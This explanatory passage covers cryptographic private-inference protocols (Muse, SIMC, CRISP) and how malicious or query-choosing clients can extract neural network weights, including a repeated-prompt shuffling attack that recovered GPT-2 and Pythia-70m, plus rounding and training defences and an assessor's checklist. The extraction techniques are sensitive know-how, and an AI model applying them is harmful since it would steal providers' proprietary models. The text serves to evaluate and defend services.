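In the worked example, the client held 12 and the server −7 as shares of the hidden value 5. The client could replace 12 with any other number, and the server had no way to tell. Authenticated shares let the server detect such a change. The server picks a secret key k, and the parties hold shares of both y and k·y, a check value called a message authentication code (MAC). If the client adds d to its share of y, it must also add k·d to its share of the check value to avoid detection, but it doesn't know k.

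Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101 and k = 37. The check value for 5 is 37 · 5 = 185, which wraps around to 84. The client's share of it is 60 and the server's is 24.

| Client's behaviour | Hidden value | 37 times the value | Sum of the check shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 84 | 84 |
| Subtracts 10 from its share of y | −5 | 17 | 84 |
| Also adds 34 to its check share | −5 | 17 | 17 |

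Only 34 works here, because 37 · (−10) = −370 wraps around to 34. Each of the 101 possible keys requires a different correction, and the client can't learn anything about the key from its shares, so a guess succeeds with probability 1/101. Real protocols use far more possible keys. Fang and colleagues give 44 bits as a common key size, which reduces the chance to about one in 18 trillion.

In the CRISP protocol, the server runs one check for the whole prediction. For every hidden value, each party calculates its share of the mismatch between the check value and k times that hidden value. If the client was honest, the two shares add up to zero. After the last layer, the server sends a random multiplier for each mismatch, and the client returns its share of the weighted sum. The server adds its own share and stops if the total isn't zero. Without the random multipliers, a client could shift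 one value by 10 and another by −10 so that the mismatches cancel.

The server runs this check before it releases its share of the logits, so a client that fails gets no prediction.

### What happens to ERASE, PASS and MASK

The client could shift a value by d before the ReLU and by g after it. CRISP checks that the number entering the ReLU matches the output of the linear layer, and that the number entering the next linear layer matches the output of the ReLU.

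ERASE fails before the ReLU because d = −D, even if the client injects nothing afterwards. PASS fails both before and after the ReLU. MASK shifts every position in the layer by D or −D, so it fails at all of them at once.

The check also stops SEEK, the label-only attack. SEEK's shifts before and after the ReLU often cancel and leave the prediction unchanged, so a server that checked only the final answer would miss them. With authenticated shares, the server compares the values at each step, before a later shift can undo an earlier one. In a label-only service, the check must also cover the joint step that finds the largest logit, because the SEEK client shifts the logits there.

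Detecting the attack matters as much as denying the attacker a prediction. An honest client fails the check only if its software or connection is faulty, so a provider can suspend an account after one or two failures. SEEK, by contrast, needed about 536 million queries for ResNet-18, most of them with shifts.

A failed check still gives the client one bit of information. In a selective failure attack, the client makes changes that the server detects only for some hidden values. The client then learns about those values from whether the server stops. Fang and colleagues leave out a separate test for this attack. They argue that the client would learn only whether all the values involved are zero, which is very unlikely in a neural network, and that other incorrect inputs would fail the final check anyway.

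### Two details that can weaken the check

The client's odds of guessing the correction are one over the number of keys only if the modulus is prime. CRISP uses a power of two, as computers do naturally, which makes some shifts much easier to hide. The same problem occurs modulo 100, where shifting a value by 50 requires a correction of 50k, where k is the key. This is 0 if the key is even and 50 if it is odd, so the client guesses right half the time.

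An attacker can also use a shift of half the modulus. With a modulus of 100, this turns 5 into 55, which represents −45, so the ReLU outputs zero. Fang and colleagues therefore adopt a known remedy and calculate with s extra bits, which reduces the chance that cheating succeeds to 2⁻ˢ, or about one in a trillion with 40 extra bits. However, they ran their speed tests with 32-bit numbers, so a deployment with the extra bits may be slower.

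The published version of CRISP also seems to fail to detect a shift before the output layer. After each ReLU, the client encrypts the value and its check value separately, and also sends a ciphertext that combines them. The server tests the separate ciphertexts but applies the next layer's weights to the combined one. In most layers, a client that altered only the combined ciphertext would fail the check at the next ReLU. But no ReLU follows the output layer, and Fang and colleagues' formula for the total mismatch has no term for a change after the last ReLU. A client could then inject values there and read the output layer's weights from the logits, unless the software separately ensures that the ciphertexts agree.

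### Muse, SIMC, SIMC 2.0 and CRISP

Producing a check value for each ReLU output takes the most work in authentication. A garbled circuit works on single bits, so multiplying two long numbers takes a very large circuit. The four protocols differ mainly in how they avoid or reduce this work.

Muse extends Delphi, a semi-honest protocol that does most of its encryption work before the client's input arrives. To evaluate a garbled circuit, the client needs a label for each bit of its share. Delphi lets the client request labels for any share, but in Muse the parties first test the share against its check value, and the client receives usable labels only if the share passes. Lehmkuhl and colleagues call this step conditional disclosure of secrets.

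Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *SIMC*, moved the multiplication out of the circuit. In binary, 5 is 101, so it has a 1 in the positions worth 1 and 4. For each bit, the server prepares a random pad and the same pad plus k. The client can open only the number that matches the true bit, and it can't tell which of the two it has opened. With k = 37:

| Bit worth | True bit | Server's pad | Client opens |
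|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 57 |
| 2 | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 45 |

The client computes 1·57 + 2·61 + 4·45 = 359. The server computes −(1·20 + 2·61 + 4·8) = −174. The two results add to 185, or 37 · 5, so the parties hold shares of the check value without multiplying anything inside the circuit.

Xu and colleagues made the circuit about two-thirds smaller in SIMC 2.0. They wrote the ReLU as y multiplied by a bit that is 1 for positive y and 0 otherwise. Only the test for that bit stays in the circuit, and a more efficient protocol on authenticated shares does the multiplication. They also rearranged the encrypted numbers in the linear layers to avoid rotations, the most computationally intensive operation in those layers.

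CRISP replaces garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys. Each party evaluates its key on the same number, y plus a random pad, and the two results add up to the ReLU output. A second pair of keys gives k times that output, so the check value needs no extra messages. For 32-bit numbers, the parties exchange 8 bytes per ReLU in one round.

In its linear layers, CRISP stores the value and the check value as the real and imaginary parts of a complex number, so one encrypted multiplication updates both. For example, multiplying 5 + 185i by a weight of 3 gives 15 + 555i, and the check value is still 37 times the value.

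| Protocol | Baseline | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Equivalent semi-honest protocol | 1.7 to 2.2 times slower and 1.4 times the communication, after preparation |
| Muse | Earlier protocols against malicious clients | 13.4 to 21 times faster, 2 to 3.6 times less communication |
| SIMC | Muse | Up to 11.4 times faster, 23 to 29 times less communication |
| SIMC 2.0 | SIMC | 2.3 to 4.3 times faster on large image classifiers |
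| CRISP | SIMC | Up to 43% less time and up to 94% less communication |

The Muse row with the low overhead figure omits most of the protocol's overhead, because Lehmkuhl and colleagues moved the heaviest work into the preparation phase. Their slides show about 20 times as much communication as Delphi in that phase. Xu and colleagues put the overall overhead at 15 times or more.

Fang and colleagues compared CRISP with the original SIMC, although SIMC 2.0 had appeared four years earlier, so the last two rows don't show that CRISP is the fastest. Its 43% reduction in time is a speed-up of about 1.8, which is below the range for SIMC 2.0, but the tests used different networks and machines. CRISP's clearest advantage is that it sends less data. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it cut the data sent during a prediction from 2,244 MB to 136 MB and the time from 34.5 to 22.4 seconds. Accuracy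 fell from 81.61% to 81.56%.

CRISP also needs someone to generate the function keys honestly. Fang and colleagues suggest a semi-trusted dealer, a trusted third party, or a separate protocol that resists malicious parties. The choice affects the overhead and whom the provider has to trust.

Chandran and colleagues reported in 2022 that SIMC outperformed even the best semi-honest system of the time. Semi-honest protocols have since become much faster, so providers still have a reason to choose one. OptiPrime takes 2.9 seconds on ResNet-18, while CRISP takes 22.4 seconds on a smaller network, although CRISP ran on a laptop processor.

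### When SIMC might leak hidden values

Fang and colleagues found that SIMC could become insecure if a developer combined it with certain ways of speeding up garbled circuits. Each output wire of a SIMC circuit carries a selection bit, which the client uses to choose which encrypted number to open. If every query uses a new circuit, the selection bit looks random. But some researchers have designed garbled circuits that a client can evaluate on many inputs with the same labels. In such a circuit, a selection bit of 1 on a given wire might always correspond to a true bit of 0, so the client could see when the true bit changes.

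SIMC's circuit outputs the bits of both the pre-activation and the ReLU result. A client that decoded them would know the inputs and outputs of the linear layers between the ReLUs, and could use linear regression to solve for those layers' weights. Fang and colleagues tested this on a fully connected layer and recovered its weights and biases with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

This client follows every step, so it always passes the server's check. SIMC's security proof covers the basic protocol with fresh circuits, so the finding doesn't break SIMC as published. Some other circuit optimisations remove the selection bits, so the client can't choose the right number and the protocol stops working.

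### Giving the client nothing to alter

A provider can also avoid tampering by keeping the client out of the intermediate steps. CryptoNets, for example, ran the whole network under homomorphic encryption, which was slow but left the client with no shares to shift.

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (May 2026) cites several newer systems that run transformers under fully homomorphic encryption on GPUs. Non-linear layers are still the main bottleneck, and many designs replace functions such as GELU with polynomial approximations.

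The same paper uses "full-model encryption" for any design that reveals only the final output, including designs where the client and server hold additive shares between layers. Those designs hide the intermediate values from an honest client, but a malicious client can still shift them unless the protocol authenticates the shares. The phrase alone therefore doesn't show that a design is protected against a malicious client.

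An ordinary web service also gives the client no intermediate step, but the provider then sees the customer's data.

### Why shuffling fails

Shuffling is an alternative that seems to add little overhead. If the server changes the order of the neurons before the client handles their shares, a client that shifts the third share doesn't know which neuron it has affected. Chen and Fan argue that this would increase the work SEEK requires by only a constant factor.

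A secret neuron order gives the output layer limited protection when a service returns logits. If the server uses the same order for every query, the client recovers the weights in that order, and the copy works equally well. If the server draws a new order each time, the client can still erase the whole last hidden layer, since that requires the same shift at every position. It then injects 1 at any position and reads one column of weights, without knowing in advance which one. To see every column, the client needs an average of 8.3 queries instead of four for four neurons, and about 3,500 instead of 512 for 512 neurons.

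The transformer systems mentioned earlier shuffle hidden values so that the client can calculate the non-linear layers without encryption. Under encryption, these layers can take 75% to 90% of the total time, and avoiding this makes inference tens of times faster. A list of 100 values has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, and the systems' designers concluded that a client could never guess the right one.

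The attack in the May 2026 paper works without a guess, by having the client submit the same prompt repeatedly. Private inference protocols often round the last bit of a number up or down at random, so the hidden values differ very slightly each time. The client might see (0.31, −1.20, 0.75) in one query and (0.750004, 0.310000, −1.199996) in the next. It can put both lists in the same order by matching each number to its nearest neighbour. In the tests, more than 98% of the matches were correct. The client then uses the small differences between queries to form the equations for the weights.

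Recovering Pythia-70m took 32,768 queries, and recovering GPT-2 took about 49,000. At commercial prices for very short answers, each attack would cost less than a dollar, although a private inference service might charge more. Ignoring their order, the recovered weights typically differed from the originals by 0.0001 to 0.01.

These errors made the copies worse at predicting text. Perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts text poorly, was 44.46 for the Pythia-70m copy, compared with 31.81 for the original, and 47.92 for the GPT-2 copy, compared with 21.11. After at most six minutes of further training, the copies' perplexity fell to 32.43 and 21.15, close to the originals. Recovery was less accurate for the larger model, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

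Authenticated shares would not stop this attack either, because the client follows the protocol and only studies the values that the server reveals.

### Ordinary queries pass every check

A client that chooses its inputs carefully but follows the protocol also passes every check and receives every prediction. Carlini and colleagues note that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand attackers who choose the inputs. They argue that it would be very surprising if neural networks withstood such attackers, since nobody designs them to.

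In one common situation, ordinary queries are enough for a quick and complete extraction, without masking anything. The hospital in the earlier example retrained only the last layer of a public ResNet-18. Anyone can run the public layers at home and calculate the 512 numbers that enter the last layer for a given image. If the hospital's service returns all five logits, each query gives five linear equations for the secret weights and biases. With 513 suitably varied images, an attacker can solve for all 2,565 of them.

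### Rounding the outputs

Rounding a model's outputs is one of the oldest defences. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested it on models simpler than deep networks. Rounding probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened an equation-solving attack, but the attack still far outperformed one that used only labels. Rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack on classification trees, but rounding had no effect on the attack on regression trees.

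The later attacks on ReLU networks rely on tiny steps around a threshold point, which makes them more sensitive to rounding. In an MIT course project, Noman and colleagues tested the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues on nine networks, training each of three small architectures three times. The attack succeeded on eight of the nine at full precision and on none when the service rounded to multiples of 2⁻³¹, which changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion.

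Researchers have designed an attack that gets around rounding by taking larger steps between queries. Suppose the output rises by 2 per unit of input, and the service rounds to the nearest 0.1. Moving the input by 0.001 in each direction changes the true output by 0.004, which rounding usually hides. Moving it by 1 in each direction changes the output by 4. Rounding can alter that difference by at most 0.1, so the attacker learns the slope to within 2.5%.

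The attacker's steps can't be arbitrarily large because they must stay on one linear piece of the function. Coarser rounding requires longer steps, which eventually cross a neuron's threshold.

| Rounded to multiples of | Network 20-10-1 | Network 40-20-1 | Average change to outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻³¹ | 3 of 3 extracted | 3 of 3 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2⁻¹⁹ | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | not reported |
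| 2⁻¹⁷ | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | not reported |
| 2⁻¹⁵ | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 5 in a million |
| 2⁻⁷ | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 in 1,000 |

Noman and colleagues counted a model as extracted if the copy's average output error was below 50%, which is a loose standard. The best copies at the finest rounding had errors of around 0.01%.

One study concludes that rounding to multiples of 2⁻⁷ is safe, but a result in the same study contradicts this. On a network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons, the attack produced a copy with an error of about 11% at that setting and failed only with coarser rounding. This was a single network, but the result suggests that a level of rounding that is safe for one architecture may not be safe for another.

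Adding random noise has a similar limitation, because an attacker can repeat a query and average the outputs. Returning only a label is the most extreme form of rounding, but Ito and colleagues still extracted small networks from labels alone, using billions of queries. These measures increase the number of queries an attacker needs, so they work best together with a limit on queries.

### Training neurons to be alike

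In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) proposed changing the weights instead of the outputs. Their method, TraintoDefend, adds a penalty during training for differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer. They argue that if two neurons switch at the same inputs, an attacker can't isolate either one's signature.

The argument doesn't work for neurons that are exactly alike. Suppose two neurons both have weights (1, −2), with outgoing weights 3 and 2. When they switch together, the gradient changes by 3·(1, −2) + 2·(1, −2) = (5, −10), which is a multiple of (1, −2). The attacker can replace both with one neuron whose outgoing weight is 5 and get the same outputs. If the second neuron instead has weights (1.1, −1.9), the combined change is (5.2, −9.8), which isn't a multiple of either neuron's weights. The defence therefore needs neurons that differ slightly and still switch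 within the same tiny step.

Kurian and Aysu tested networks with up to 100,480 parameters. Extraction took between 14 minutes and four hours without the defence, but had not succeeded after 48 hours with it. The defence changed accuracy on MNIST by less than one percentage point and adds no computation when the model makes predictions. In some models they protected only the first layer, since the attacker has to recover it before the later ones.

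Kurian and Aysu also estimated how often a random input would put the two least similar neurons in different states. For one network, the defence reduced this probability from 0.74 to 0.0017. That is still about one input in 590, which is frequent compared with the 5.65 million queries used in the attack on the unprotected network. They acknowledge that the defence "does not improve the theoretical security" and only makes the search harder in practice.

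### How SimBreak gets around it

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues showed that the defence had stopped the existing program for a different reason. They examined threshold points in six protected MNIST networks and tried about 1.6 million small steps around them. No step of about 0.00003 or less switched two first-layer neurons at once, so the attacker could still measure each neuron separately.

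The program failed when it grouped the measurements. It treated two signatures as belonging to the same neuron if about ten of their 784 weights agreed after rescaling. In a protected network, signatures from different neurons easily pass this test. One false match joins two whole groups, so the errors spread. In the network with 64 neurons per layer, the program made 50,074 false matches and mixed up all 64 first-layer neurons. It made no false matches in the unprotected version.

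SimBreak, the attack by Wu and colleagues, compares all the weights at once. For example, the first three entries of the signatures (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 6, −8) agree up to a factor of 2, so a rule that required three matches would group them. SimBreak scales the second signature by the factor that brings it closest to the first, here about −0.03. The remaining difference is 99.8% of the first signature's length, so the two belong to different neurons. For two measurements of the same neuron, it would be close to zero. SimBreak also compares the biases using the same factor, which separates neurons with parallel weights but different thresholds.

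With this change, recovery of first-layer signatures rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks. The largest relative error was about two in ten million.

Wu and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could go on to recover the signs, the later layers or a complete copy of the network. Recovering the signs could be difficult, because the neuron wiggle gives uncertain answers for neurons with similar weights. However, the protected layers had at most 64 neurons and 784 inputs, so an attacker might be able to change one pre-activation at a time instead of using the wiggle. The experiments also covered only networks with a single numerical output, and didn't include label-only services, query limits, input filters or added noise.

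The rounding and TraintoDefend results share a weakness as evidence of security. Both defences stopped an existing attack program but lost much of their effect once someone adapted the program to them.

### Checks for an assessor

The order matters, because a failure in the first five checks can expose the weights however well the provider restricts ordinary queries.

1. Find out what the client sends and receives during one prediction. If it sends an input and receives only an answer, go to check 6. The service fails this check if nobody can produce a complete list of messages, or if the client handles numbers from hidden layers and the provider believed it didn't.

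2. Check whether the client ever sees hidden values in readable form. The usual sign of failure is client software that calculates GELU, softmax or another activation itself. Shuffling the values doesn't change the verdict.

3. Read the threat model in the protocol's security proof. If the proof assumes that clients are semi-honest or "honest but curious", a malicious client can probably shift hidden values. A limit on queries may not compensate for this. With five logits, a client needs only 513 queries to read the last layer of ResNet-18.

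4. On a test installation, change one share by a small amount before a ReLU, after a ReLU and at the final step, in separate runs. The server should stop every time without releasing an answer. If the client receives a prediction in any of these runs, the check doesn't cover that share. Test the output layer separately, since no later ReLU will reveal a change there.

5. Compare the software with the version that the proof covers. Warning signs include garbled circuits that serve more than one query, a power-of-two modulus without extra bits, and keys that the client can influence during the preparation phase.

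6. List everything an ordinary answer contains and which inputs the service accepts. Logits with many decimal places, together with unrestricted numerical inputs, provide the conditions that most extraction attacks assume. If the provider built the model on public layers, count only the secret parameters. A service fails if a customer could solve for them with a few hundred normal requests.

7. Compare the number of queries an attack would need with the number a customer can make. Add up accounts that might belong to the same person, because an attacker can divide the work. A limit fails if it resets daily and nobody looks at the total over a year.

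8. For any remaining defence, ask who has tried to break it and whether they knew how it worked. A report that a published attack ran for 48 hours without success is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would come from a team that knew the defence, changed the attack to suit it and still failed.
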